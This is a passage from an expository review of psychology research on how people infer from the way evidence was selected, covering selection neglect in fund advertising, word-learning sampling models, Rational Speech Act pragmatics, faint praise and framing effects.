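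Half of the people who had read one side then read a second article with the arguments they had missed. The researchers predicted that these people would stick to their first recommendation. About two-thirds did, but enough changed their minds that, overall, they recommended merging about as often as the control group. Their confidence also fell, from 71 to 67. They seem to have been open to the missing arguments from the start. Gehlbach and colleagues contrast this result with a 1979 study of capital punishment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, and suggest that prior opinions explain the difference. The school in their own study was fictitious, so hardly anyone would have had a settled view about it.

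### People who know the evidence is unusual

Brenner and colleagues told students about the missing side, which avoided the objection that the students could not have known better. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett avoided the same objection in 1980 by telling people how typical a case was. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a summary in a psychology textbook, they gave people a vivid story about one person who abused the welfare system. The story made attitudes towards welfare less positive whether the researchers called that person typical or atypical of people on welfare.

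A story about an atypical person can still teach you something, for example that abuse of that kind happens at all. Unlike a jury's vote, an attitude also has no correct value, so one cannot say exactly how far the story should have moved it. But a reader who used the label to judge how much the story reveals about everybody else should have discounted the atypical case heavily.

Advertisers do not tell people that their evidence is one-sided. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer (2009) began by showing that mutual fund companies, which pool investors' money to buy shares and other assets, advertise their better-performing funds. The typical advertised fund ranked at the 79th percentile or higher. They then ran experiments, which Taha (2015) describes in more detail in *Selling the Outlier*.

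In one study, participants saw an advertisement for two funds from an invented company. Both funds had beaten the stock market by several percent a year. Some participants read that these were the company's only funds. For the others, the advertisement left out how many funds the company had, as real advertisements do. The two groups thought equally well of the company and were equally willing to invest in its new fund.

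When a company advertises two funds that beat the market, the total number of funds it runs should matter a great deal to investors. If each fund independently has an even chance of beating the market by luck, a company with two funds will have two winners a quarter of the time, whereas a company with thirty will almost always have at least two. Both novice investors and financial professionals failed to account for the company choosing which funds to advertise, unless the advertisement made this plain.

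Participants might have assumed that the invented company had only two funds, so the next experiment used Fidelity, one of the largest fund companies. Participants saw an advertisement for two Fidelity growth funds that had beaten the market. Those who were reminded that Fidelity ran 30 growth funds were less likely to expect its new growth fund to beat the market, and less willing to invest in it.

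Without the reminder, people were more impressed, even though they knew how advertising works. All but one participant agreed that Fidelity probably chooses funds with better-than-average past performance to advertise. That statement was somewhat leading, but when asked an open question, 77% also said that Fidelity advertises its best funds. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people understand the selection well but fail to think about the funds they have not seen.

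However, the reminder both brought the other funds to mind and gave their number, which some participants may not have known. As Taha points out, people can know that an advertiser has picked a flattering example without knowing how flattering it is. A participant who knew that Fidelity advertised its best funds, but not whether it had five or fifty, could not have worked out the right discount. The experiment therefore shows that people corrected too little, but not how much of this was due to inattention and how much to missing information.

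People may also rely on past returns for a different reason. In *Fooled by Success*, Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021) ran seven experiments on fund advertisements carrying the warning that American regulators require, and found that the warning did not work. They attribute this to the "hot hand" bias, the belief that a run of success will continue. Someone with this belief could fully account for the funds they weren't shown and still want to buy the advertised one. But the bias cannot explain why a reminder about the other funds puts people off, so selection neglect probably accounts for at least part of the Fidelity result.

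People discount testimonials to some extent. In a 2004 study for the US Federal Trade Commission, Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis showed people advertisements in which satisfied customers reported how much weight they had lost. When the customers had lost 24 to 36 pounds, 67% of participants believed that new users could expect to lose at least 20. When the customers had lost 48 to 72 pounds, 69% thought the advertisement promised a loss of at least 48, but only 39% believed that new users could expect to lose even 40. Many participants therefore doubted the larger claim, but a large minority still took the success stories as a guide to what a new customer could expect.

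### Misleading people with true facts

One-sided advertisements need not contain any lies. Yudkowsky's clever arguer is not allowed to lie, but that rule may protect listeners very little if they often fail to allow for how the evidence was selected.

Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), in *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, tested how much a persuader gains by lying. They used large language models to write news-style articles with a positive or negative slant. Some articles contained only true statements from mainstream media reports, selected to fit the slant, some exaggerated the facts, and some made them up. The researchers randomly assigned articles to readers, then measured the readers' feelings and opinions. The false articles had a large effect, but no larger than that of the articles with selected facts.

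Other experiments also find that lying gives a persuader no advantage. *Truth over falsehood* (Fay, Ransom and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *Truth Wins*) found in four experiments that messages written to be true were more persuasive than messages written to be false, and more likely to be shared. But *Why Don’t People Lie More* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025) argues that people mistakenly believe truth is more persuasive. Allen and colleagues' result does not depend on who is right, because their true articles were as slanted as their false ones.

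Their experiment measures how far selected facts can move opinion, and the objection about missing warnings applies to it as it does to the school merger, since a reader who reads one slanted article may have no idea what the writer left out. The result matters more for fact-checkers, because checking whether each statement is true would catch the fabricated articles but miss the selective ones, which moved opinion just as much.

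## Do learners notice how examples were chosen?

In the experiments on filters and one-sided cases, many participants did not take enough account of evidence they could not see. But psychologists who study how people learn words and categories have often found that learners infer a good deal from how someone chose a few examples.

In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) start from an old puzzle in which a child hears an adult use an unfamiliar word, "fep", for a Dalmatian running past. The word might mean Dalmatian, dog, animal or spotted thing, and adults rarely tell children what a word does not mean. If the child then hears "fep" used for three more Dalmatians, every meaning that fitted the first dog still fits. But "Dalmatian" now seems a much better guess than "dog", because if the word covered all dogs, it would be a suspicious coincidence that only Dalmatians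 had turned up.

### The size of a category

The coincidence is suspicious only if other dogs could have turned up. Under strong sampling, examples come at random from inside the category, so a category h with |h| members yields any particular member with probability 1/|h|. For n examples that all belong to h, the probability is

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

and it is zero if any of them lies outside h. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. The same examples are more probable if the category is small, and this advantage grows with every example.

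Take a town with 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and suppose you see three feps, all Dalmatians. If "fep" means Dalmatian, the probability of seeing those three is (1/10)³, or one in a thousand. If it means dog, the probability is (1/100)³, or one in a million. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian". (The formula lets the same dog appear twice. If it can't, the ratio is about 1,350.)

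Under weak sampling, somebody picks the examples without regard to the category, and the learner then finds out whether they belong to it. Suppose you stop the first three dogs that come round the corner, they happen to be Dalmatians, and a local confirms that each is a fep. The word's meaning had no influence on which dogs you stopped, and the local would have said yes whether "fep" meant Dalmatian or dog. The likelihood is therefore the same for every category that contains all three dogs, and the likelihood ratio between the two meanings is 1 to 1.

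Your conclusion should also depend on what you believed beforehand. If you thought "dog" was ten times as likely as "Dalmatian", a single Dalmatian under strong sampling brings you to even odds, and three bring you to 100 to 1 for "Dalmatian". You should then give a poodle about a 1% chance of being a fep. Under weak sampling, that chance stays at 91% however many Dalmatians you see. Some prior beliefs are essential, because otherwise the best-scoring category would always be the one containing only the examples.

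Xu and Tenenbaum found that adults and four-year-olds both followed this pattern, extending a new word less widely when three examples all came from one narrow category. The formula does not include timing, so it should not matter whether the examples arrive together or one after another. But Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that the effect disappeared when people saw the examples one at a time, which suggested that memory and attention were responsible. Lewis and Frank (2018) later reproduced both results and attributed the disagreement to the order of the trials, not the timing of the examples.

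### Who picked the examples?

Three similar examples might narrow a learner's guess about a word's meaning just by drawing attention to what they share. In a separate study, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether learners consider who chose the examples by keeping the examples the same and changing who picked them. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word pointed out three objects of the same narrow kind. In the other, the teacher pointed out one object and the learner picked two more, which the teacher confirmed.

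Both groups ended up with three matching objects. The learner's own picks are weak evidence of the word's meaning, because the teacher would have confirmed them whether that meaning was narrow or broad. In the dog example, only the teacher's Dalmatian would count as evidence, and the ratio would fall from 1,000:1 to 10:1. As predicted, learners interpreted the word more narrowly when the teacher had picked all three objects. Among adults the difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, but there were only 14 of them, and the margin of error ran from almost no effect to a very large one.

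Lewis and Frank (2016), in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, repeated the experiment five times with a total of almost 1,200 adults. The difference was in the same direction every time, but it was statistically significant only in the last two experiments. Combining all the results, including the originals, gave an effect of about 0.5 standard deviations, a third of the first estimate for adults. The last experiment is the most convincing because Lewis and Frank fixed its sample of 500 in advance. Its effect was 0.7 standard deviations.

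The first three experiments used objects that varied more within each narrow category, which may have blurred the categories and weakened the effect. Lewis and Frank caution against giving this explanation much weight, since their experiments also differed in other ways. They also excluded learners who had picked a different kind of object, a rule that could not apply when the teacher picked all the objects. Those learners probably suspected a broad meaning, so excluding them may have made the effect look smaller than it was.

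### Varied evidence and similar evidence

People are more willing to conclude that all mammals have some biological property if they learn that lions and cows share it than if they learn that lions and tigers do. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) argues that this preference for varied evidence should depend on how the animals were chosen.

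Suppose you learn that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine. There are 36 species of canine and about 5,000 of mammal. If someone picked two names at random from a list of leptine producers, they would be nearly 20,000 times as likely to pick dogs and wolves if only canines produce it as if all mammals do. If someone picked the two animals first and then tested them, the results are equally probable either way. Now suppose the animals are dogs and koalas. Mammals are the only category in the example that includes both, so a learner should conclude that all mammals produce leptine, however the pair was chosen. The selection process should therefore matter mostly when the examples are similar to each other.

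Hayes and colleagues asked 184 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that every member of a category had a property that three of its members shared. The three might be varied, such as dogs, rats and whales, or similar, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels. Half the participants read that somebody had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of living things with the property. The other half read that a student had found the examples by opening a book at random pages, and they answered extra questions about haphazard sets such as chickens, condors and coconuts.

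Varied examples were more convincing than similar ones in both groups, but the gap was much smaller when the examples seemed random. The group with random examples also gave higher ratings overall, 5.2 against 4.3. It follows from the size principle that random examples support a broader conclusion than helpful ones. Three similar animals suggest that only animals like them have the property if someone chose them on purpose, but not if they came up by chance.

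The instructions may account for some of this difference. One group was told that the examples illustrated "variety", which is close to telling them to look for it. Even so, about 30% of that group showed little or no preference for varied examples.

### Sentences nobody says

Absent examples can be informative too. English speakers say both "I gave the hat to her" and "I gave her the hat", but not "I donated the shop a hat". Children learn this even though adults seldom correct their grammar. One explanation is that children notice they never hear "donated" used this way. Its absence is good evidence that the form is wrong if the sentences children hear are a sample of what speakers of the language say, as strong sampling assumes.

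Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*, taught 22 adults an artificial language with four verbs. One verb appeared 18 times in one word order and never in another order that some of the other verbs allowed. Half of the participants heard an adult speaker of the language produce the grammatical sentences and a child produce the ungrammatical ones. The other half guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and were then told the answer, so they had no reason to think that the sentences reflected what speakers tend to say. Both groups received the same sentences and the same information about which were grammatical.

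People who had listened to speakers overwhelmingly judged the combination missing from the examples ungrammatical, while most of those who had sorted sentences judged it grammatical. But when producing their own sentences, the sorters used the missing combination only 20% of the time, and the two groups did not differ reliably in how often they used it. The sorters had apparently noticed that it was rare without treating this as evidence that it was wrong. The difference in judgements appeared again in a language with a fifth verb, and in one where learners had to work out which words could be contracted.

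The people who had listened to speakers were also more cautious in general. In the first experiment, they had heard one verb in two word orders, but they accepted sentences with that verb only about 70% of the time, while the sorters accepted them every time. Many listeners said afterwards that they had not expected a verb to allow two orders. This caution cannot explain the whole result, because the gap between the groups was larger for the missing combination than for the others. But when Hsu and Griffiths removed the ungrammatical examples from the listeners' version, the difference was only marginally significant. They tested only adults, so the experiments do not establish that children learn their first language this way.

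### Evidence that could not have turned up

Hsu and Griffiths's listeners could imagine a speaker who avoided a sentence. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, studied mechanical filters, with no speaker to reason about. Their model uses a function S(d), which equals 1 if an observation d can reach the learner and 0 if the filter blocks it. The learner asks how probable d is among the observations that can get through:

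P(d | h, S) = S(d) P(d | h) / Σ S(d′) P(d′ | h)

The sum runs over every possible observation d′. Observations that the filter blocks add nothing to the sum, so their absence is not evidence for or against a hypothesis.

In the first experiment, 100 students imagined that they were scientists on an unexplored island. They saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood", and estimated how many animals of other kinds would have it. Some read that the scientists had only had time to sample small birds, so the absence of other animals was no evidence about their blood. Others read that a screening test had admitted only animals with plaxium. Since any animal with plaxium could then have appeared, 20 small birds in a row suggest that few other animals have it. As the model predicts, students in this second group were less willing to extend the property to other animals. Seeing five other animals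 without plaxium changed their estimates little, presumably because they had already inferred that few other animals had it. The same five animals sharply lowered the estimates of students who thought that only small birds had been eligible.

The size principle implies that this difference should grow with the number of examples, and it did. In the second experiment, 225 people learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. A robot had collected the rocks either with a claw that could hold only small ones or with a camera that detected plaxium. After seeing two small rocks with plaxium, the two groups made similar judgements about whether large rocks contained it. After six, the camera group was clearly more doubtful that they did, and the gap was wider after twelve.

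A third prediction had less support. If large rocks are rare on the planet, even the camera would seldom find one, so their absence should mean less. Hayes and colleagues told 789 people whether large rocks were rare or common. People used this information, but it did not shrink the difference between the claw and the camera as the model predicted. Three similar experiments did not find this effect either, and only a later one supported the prediction.

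Infants seem to make a related inference when they can see what the person is choosing from. In a 2010 study by Hyowon Gweon, Joshua Tenenbaum and Laura Schulz, 15-month-olds watched an experimenter take three squeaking blue balls from a box. If most of the balls in the box were blue, the infants tended to expect a yellow ball to squeak too. They were less likely to expect this if most were yellow, because drawing three blue balls in a row would then suggest that the experimenter was picking blue on purpose.

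These findings are compatible with Enke's, whose participants also understood a mechanical filter but on average corrected only about halfway. Hayes and colleagues tested whether people who heard about different filters gave different answers, and had no correct rating to compare them with, so people who corrected halfway would easily pass. *Censor Detection* (Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp, 2021) later compared people's answers about censored samples with several models. A model that averaged people's prior expectations with the visible sample fitted better than a Bayesian model that corrected for the censoring, although the averaging model failed when people had seen very few observations. People may therefore adjust in the right direction without doing anything like the full calculation.

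### Learning from a teacher

A good teacher does not pick at random from a category. Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Thomas Griffiths (2014) modelled pedagogical sampling with two formulas, which the textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* explains:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

Here d is the set of examples, h is the concept, P(h) is the learner's prior belief in h, and α is how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. The teacher chooses examples based on what the learner will conclude, and the learner draws conclusions based on what the teacher would choose. To solve the two formulas together, the modellers start with weak sampling and calculate each in turn until the values stop changing.

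Suppose "fep" means either Dalmatian or dog, with equal probability, and the teacher can show one dog, either a Dalmatian or a poodle. A learner who assumes weak sampling stays at 50% after seeing a Dalmatian, but would be certain that "fep" means "dog" after seeing a poodle. With α set to 1, a teacher who means "dog" will therefore show the poodle twice as often as the Dalmatian. A learner who knows this should give "Dalmatian" a probability of 75% after seeing one, because a teacher who meant "dog" would have shown it only a third of the time. The poodle is then an even better choice for "dog", and repeating the reasoning raises the learner's belief in "Dalmatian" after seeing one to 83%, then 88%, and eventually close to certainty. If the teacher had picked at random between the dogs that fit the word, that belief would be 67%.

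Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which a rectangle is hidden on a blank area and the learner sees points inside it. The most useful points a teacher can show are at the corners. People who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew tighter rectangles, with the points in the corners, than people who believed no teacher was involved.

The model assumes that the teacher and the learner are considering the same possibilities. This is often false, and reasoning about the teacher's choice doesn't help much if the teacher never thought of the alternative the learner is worried about. The textbook chapter describes a 2023 study in which Rosie Aboody and colleagues had 20 people teach a rule to 200 others by choosing examples. About half of the learners got the rule. When the researchers gave the same examples to a model that considered at most 55 possible rules, it found the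 right one from 75% of the teachers' sets of examples. With 95 possible rules, it succeeded with 55% of them. The researchers concluded that learners were probably considering more complicated rules than the teachers had in mind.

Even when it works, the inference can lead learners to miss things. Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy that could do several things. In one condition, an experimenter who seemed to know the toy showed them that pulling a tube made it squeak. These children discovered fewer of the toy's other functions than children who saw the experimenter set off the squeak by accident. According to the model, the children who were taught reasoned that a knowledgeable teacher would have shown them anything else the toy could do. In support of this reading, children explored more when the experimenter gave the same demonstration but broke off straight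 afterwards, as if called away, presumably because the interruption explained why the lesson was so short.

Six- and seven-year-olds judge teachers by what they leave out. Gweon and colleagues (2014) let children of this age play with a toy until they knew that it had either one function or four. The children then watched a teacher demonstrate one function to a puppet that had never seen the toy. The demonstration was the same in both cases, but children who knew about the other three functions rated the teacher lower. In a further experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy. Children who had seen this teacher leave out functions explored the new toy more widely, so they no longer assumed that the teacher had shown them everything it did.

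### When nobody explains the choice

Participants in most learning experiments, like people in everyday life, aren't told how the examples were chosen. Several researchers suspect that adults then assume the choice was deliberate. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues point out that earlier studies found strong preferences for varied evidence without mentioning selection. Hsu and Griffiths make the same point about experiments in which people treated absent sentences as ungrammatical. Marjorie Rhodes, Susan Gelman and Daniel Brickman found in 2010 that five-year-olds gave weight to variety only when an expert presented the examples, whereas adults did so even when a novice presented them.

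This evidence is indirect. People might prefer varied examples simply because they resemble more members of the category, which was the standard explanation before researchers considered sampling. A more direct test was inconclusive. In *Changing your mind about the data*, Hayes, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed 50 people small birds with plaxium without saying how the birds had been collected. Their judgements did not differ clearly from those of people who knew that only small birds could appear, or of people who knew that only animals with plaxium could appear.

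People may also differ in how they assume examples were chosen. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, treat weak and strong sampling as two ends of a scale and found large differences in where people fall on it. A cover story about how the examples arose does not always move people far along that scale, so Hayes, Navarro and colleagues reinforced their story about the student and the book with haphazard extra questions. This combination had worked better in the past than a story alone.

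It can matter when people are told how examples were chosen. Keith Ransom and colleagues (2022) found that explaining the selection before people saw the examples affected their conclusions, but explaining it afterwards made little difference. They suggested that beliefs about selection shape how people take in each example, so explaining it afterwards is too late. Hayes, Pham and colleagues doubted this, because Ransom's team had used unfamiliar materials such as rocks from an imaginary planet. With 281 participants and familiar animals, they found that the explanation worked about as well afterwards as before.

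The researchers then told some participants that there had been a mix-up and a different robot had collected the animals they had already seen. Participants changed their conclusions to fit the new robot. However, the researchers tested everyone's understanding of the correction and showed the whole sample again beside the right robot. Someone who learns years later that an advertiser hand-picked its examples doesn't get this help.

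People may also read intentions into the options they are given. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, offered 97 people a newspaper subscription, either online for $99 or online and in print for $125. Some also saw a print-only subscription for $125, a worse deal than getting both. Marketers have long known that such a decoy can make the better deal more attractive. Among people who saw the decoy as a deliberate offer and did not choose it, 18 of 30 bought the combined subscription. Among those who read that the decoy was on the page only because nobody had updated the website, 8 of 31 did, about the same proportion as among people who saw no decoy (11 of 33). People who saw the deliberate offer also rated access to a printed paper as more important.

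Colantonio and colleagues conclude that shoppers treat a deliberate offer as a hint about what is worth having. An earlier version of the experiment, with the online subscription at $59, produced a weaker difference that was not reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Each group had only about 30 people. People who read that a page is out of date also have other reasons to disregard its prices.

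## What do listeners infer from what a speaker left out?

If someone asks whether you have children and you answer "I have a son", they will assume you have one son and no daughters. Your answer would still be true if you had four of each. The listener assumes you would have mentioned any other children, much as the preschoolers with the squeaking toy assumed a teacher would have shown them any other functions it had.

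The philosopher Paul Grice gave the classic account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). His cooperative principle holds that people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Its maxims are that speakers should give as much information as is needed and no more, avoid saying what they believe to be false, stay relevant and be clear. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can infer things the speaker meant but did not say, which Grice called implicatures.

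The most studied example is the word "some". Strictly, "some of the apples are red" is true even if they all are, and a speaker can add "in fact, all of them are" without contradiction. But listeners usually conclude that not all the apples are red, because a speaker who knew that they were would have said "all". Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" is a weaker term than "all" on the same scale.

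### The Rational Speech Act model

Grice explained why the listener should doubt that all the apples are red, but not how strong that doubt should be. The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, quantifies it. Goodman and Stuhlmüller applied the model to the word "some" in *Knowledge and Implicature* (2013).

Suppose there are three apples. One, two or three of them are red, and you think these possibilities are equally likely. A speaker who has seen all three apples can say either "some are red" or "all are red". The calculation starts with an imaginary literal listener, who only rules out whatever would make the statement false:

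L₀(s | w) ∝ ⟦w⟧(s) × P(s)

Here s is the state of the world, w is the speaker's words, P(s) is the listener's prior belief in s, and ⟦w⟧(s) is 1 if the words are true in that state and 0 otherwise. "Some" is true in all three states, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/3. "All" is true only if three apples are red, so the listener who hears it is certain that three are red.

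The next step is a speaker who wants the literal listener to believe the truth. The more probability a statement would lead that listener to give the true state, the more likely the speaker is to choose it:

S(w | s) ∝ L₀(s | w)^α

As in the model of teaching, α sets how strongly the speaker favours the most helpful choice. When α is 0, the speaker picks a true statement at random. Suppose α = 1 and all three apples are red. The literal listener would give the truth a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 1/3 after hearing "some", so the speaker says "all" three-quarters of the time and "some" one-quarter of the time. If only one or two apples are red, "all" is false, so the speaker always says "some".

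The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(s | w) ∝ S(w | s) × P(s)

| Red apples | Literal listener after "some" | Speaker's chance of saying "some" | Pragmatic listener after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/9 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/9 |

The pragmatic listener lowers the probability that all three apples are red from 1/3 to 1/9. The reasoning is the same as with the red ball in the bag. A speaker who has seen one or two red apples is four times as likely to say "some" as a speaker who has seen three. The inference is stronger if the speaker is more careful, which means a higher α. The probability of three red apples falls to about 5% with α = 2, and to about 1% with α = 3.4, the value that best fitted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data.

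One could add a speaker who reasons about the pragmatic listener, then a listener who reasons about that speaker, and so on. With α = 1, another round lowers 1/9 to 1/21. Game theorists often assume, as the modellers of teaching did, that people reason through many such rounds, but Goodman and Stuhlmüller stop after one because that was enough to fit their results.

What the listener infers also depends heavily on what else the speaker could have said. If "all" were not an option, the listener would learn nothing from "some". If the speaker could also say "some but not all", the pragmatic listener's probability of three red apples would be 24% instead of 11%, because a speaker who had seen one or two red apples would often have chosen the more precise phrase. Modellers can reduce this problem by assuming that longer phrases take the speaker more effort. But they have to choose the list of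 alternatives and how much effort each one takes, and a poor choice can make the prediction inaccurate.

### When the speaker has seen only part of the evidence

Now suppose the speaker has looked at only two of the three apples and both are red. The third might be green, and a speaker in the model never says anything that might be false, so the speaker says "some" whatever the colour of the third apple. A listener who knows how much the speaker has seen should stay at 1/3.

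Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested this with 50 people online. In one scenario, Laura's company has received three letters, and such letters almost always have cheques inside. Laura says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three of the letters and that some of them have cheques inside. Participants divided an imaginary $100 among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had looked at every letter, participants bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had looked at only one or two letters, their bets on three were not reliably lower than their bets on two.

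Some participants suspected that Laura knew more than she had seen. When she had looked at two letters, they bet an average of $35 that she knew exactly how many had cheques. The main analysis left out answers from people whose view of Laura's knowledge was not what the researchers had intended. This can bias a result, but a second analysis used every answer, along with each person's own view of what Laura knew. The model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average bets in both analyses.

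A second experiment, with 50 more people, is harder to explain without the model. This time Laura gave a number. If she has looked at two letters and says that one has a cheque inside, she cannot have found two, or she would have said so. The third letter may still contain a cheque, so the total should be one or two but not three. Participants bet less on three than on one, but not reliably less on two than on one. When Laura had looked at all three letters, they took "one" to mean exactly one. So when her knowledge was incomplete, they kept the part of the inference that it supported instead of dropping the inference entirely.

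### A message from a four-year-old

Listeners may also allow for how well a speaker can choose words. Mayn, Loy and Demberg studied this in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, using a game in which a speaker refers to one of three objects by sending a picture of a colour or a shape. In one display, the objects are a red square, a red triangle and something that is not red, and the speaker sends "red". The speaker can send "triangle" but not "square", so a speaker who meant the triangle could have said so unambiguously. "Red" therefore probably refers to the square.

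Participants divided 100 points among the objects. Someone who takes the message literally should give the square 50. Someone certain that the speaker always sends the clearest message should give it 100. If the speaker picks a true message at random, the right answer is 67, because they always send "red" for the square but only half the time for the triangle.

Participants gave the square 71 points on average when they believed an adult had sent the message, and 57 when they believed a four-year-old had. The children were sending messages to an alien, which might itself have affected the answers, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 160 people and replaced the alien with a photograph of a child. The averages were 71 for the adult and 62 for the child. An earlier version that mentioned a child without the alien or the photograph produced no clear difference. Participants seem to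 have needed help imagining the child before they allowed for the child's limitations.

Both averages for the child are below 67, which is the right answer even for someone who thinks four-year-olds choose messages at random. So some participants must have stopped thinking about how the message was chosen. Others thought about it but got the probabilities wrong. One participant put the chance that the child had gone by colour alone at 25%, and treated this as the chance that the child meant the triangle. But a child who picks messages at random would send "triangle" for the triangle half the time, so the right figure is about 11%.

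Mayn and colleagues ran a similar game in 2024 in which participants learned that the sender was a simple computer program that did not reason about its messages. The participants treated the square and the triangle as equally likely, although "red" was still twice as probable if the program meant the square. Participants in Enke's experiments similarly neglected mechanical filters. People may consider why another person did not say "triangle" without considering how often a program would have sent that message.

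*A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews other studies which found that listeners allow for a speaker's command of the language. Sarah Fairchild and Anna Papafragou asked people to rate sentences such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", which would be less odd with "all". People thought the sentences made more sense if a non-native speaker with a strong accent had written them. In a later study, a speaker looked in a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. Participants were about twice as likely to attribute the omission to inability rather than unwillingness if the speaker was non-native.

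### Faint praise

An omission can do more than limit what a statement means. Grice's example was a reference letter for a philosophy job that praises the candidate's English and attendance but doesn't mention philosophy. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, tested a similar letter on 95 students at Cardiff University. The students read about James, who had applied to study mathematics, and rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him. They then read a reference that described him as "punctual" and said he "always did his best to look smart". Some read that it came from his maths teacher throughout his advanced course, and others that it came from a tutor who met him once a term.

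The teacher's remark about punctuality lowered the ratings by a few points, while the tutor's had no reliable effect. A further group read the teacher's high praise for James's mathematical ability before the remark, and for them the remark raised the ratings. The remark on its own counted against James because the person best placed to praise his maths had not done so, not because punctuality was a mark against him.

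Harris and colleagues account for this by treating silence as a kind of evidence. The teacher could write that James is good at maths, write that he is not, or not mention it. Silence counts against James if it is more likely when he is bad at maths than when he is good. Suppose you think he is equally likely to be either, and that the teacher would leave out his ability 10% of the time if he were good and 70% of the time if he were not. After reading a letter that leaves it out, you should give him only a 12.5% chance of being good. The tutor, who may know little about his maths, might leave it out 80% of the time if he were good and 90% if he were not, so the tutor's silence should lower your estimate only from 50% to 47%.

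The same idea explains how you can learn from a railway timetable where a train does not stop. You assume that the timetable lists every stop, so if Oxford is missing, you infer that the train does not stop there. Harris and colleagues call this assumption epistemic closure, and in their formula it can hold to any degree. A later journal article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013), presents the formula as a general account of when faint praise should backfire.

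The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor was to mention James's ability if he were good at maths and if he were not. The ratings these estimates implied had a correlation of 0.43 with the students' actual ratings, which is respectable for a model with nothing adjusted to fit the data but leaves most of the variation unexplained. The contrast between teacher and tutor is also less secure than it looks, because it was statistically significant only on a test that assumed its direction in advance. And 58 of the 62 students who read only the weak remark thought silence was more likely if James were bad at maths, so most of those who read the tutor's letter should have marked him down a little too.

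The students who marked James down thought about what was missing without Enke's reminder. Several explained their ratings by saying that the letter did not mention his ability. One likely reason they needed no reminder is that people reading a reference for a mathematics course expect a comment on maths, whereas nothing in Enke's task made people look for a 70. The students also only had to notice the omission and lower their rating, without working out by how much.

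### Half full or half empty

Speakers also choose between equivalent descriptions. A shop can label minced beef "75% lean" or "25% fat", and people expect it to taste better with the first label. Psychologists have usually treated such framing effects as irrational, since the meat is the same.

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that a speaker's choice of description is itself evidence. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) summarises their experiments, in which speakers were more likely to call a half-filled cup "half empty" if it had started out full, and listeners were more likely to infer that it had started out full if the speaker called it "half empty". *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) therefore distinguishes logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions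 are information equivalent only if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice between them.

Leong and colleagues tested whether these inferences cause framing effects. Some students read that a high-school basketball player had made 40% of his shots, and others that he had missed 60%. They then estimated what share of his shots a typical player makes. Those who read "made" estimated 42%, and those who read "missed" estimated 49%. The researchers passed each estimate on to another student, who read the player's record in both forms. These students rated the player 5.5 out of 10 if their estimate came from someone who had read "made", and 4.5 if it came from someone who had read "missed". Among students who read only one description and no estimate, ratings differed by 1.5 points between the two descriptions.

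So the inferences were enough to produce much of the framing effect. "Made" also has more pleasant associations than "missed", which could also have influenced the estimates. Leong and colleagues accept this possibility but think it is unlikely to be the main explanation, since people make similar inferences about dice and cups of water, where neither description is especially pleasant.

People who already know what is typical should have less to learn from the wording. In a second experiment with 364 people, those who knew nothing about professional basketball rated a player about 2.3 points higher when told he "made 60%" of his free throws than when told he "missed 40%". Among the most knowledgeable, the estimated gap was about 0.6. Basketball knowledge made no difference to how people responded to the wording of a medical treatment's success rate. However, only women showed the predicted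 pattern, while men showed no framing effect in the basketball task regardless of how much they knew.

Word order can also carry information. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the two are equal, but it treats boys as the standard. In the first experiment in *How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 597 Americans read a short report in which girls and boys had done equally well on maths tests. The report compared girls to boys for some readers and boys to girls for others. Everyone then had to say which sex was naturally more skilled, and identified the part of the report that had influenced them most.

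| What readers said influenced them | Chose boys after "girls as good as boys" | Chose boys after "boys as good as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison itself | 51% | 29% |
| Something else | 77% | 35% |

Holmes and colleagues also measured how well people could read this kind of sentence. Participants had to predict which word order a privately prejudiced journalist would choose, and infer a journalist's beliefs from the word order. Those who did well were more likely to choose whichever sex the report had used as the standard. The difference was modest, with average scores of 80% for those who chose that sex and 70% for the others, but it remained after the researchers controlled for reflective thinking and skill at reading emotions.

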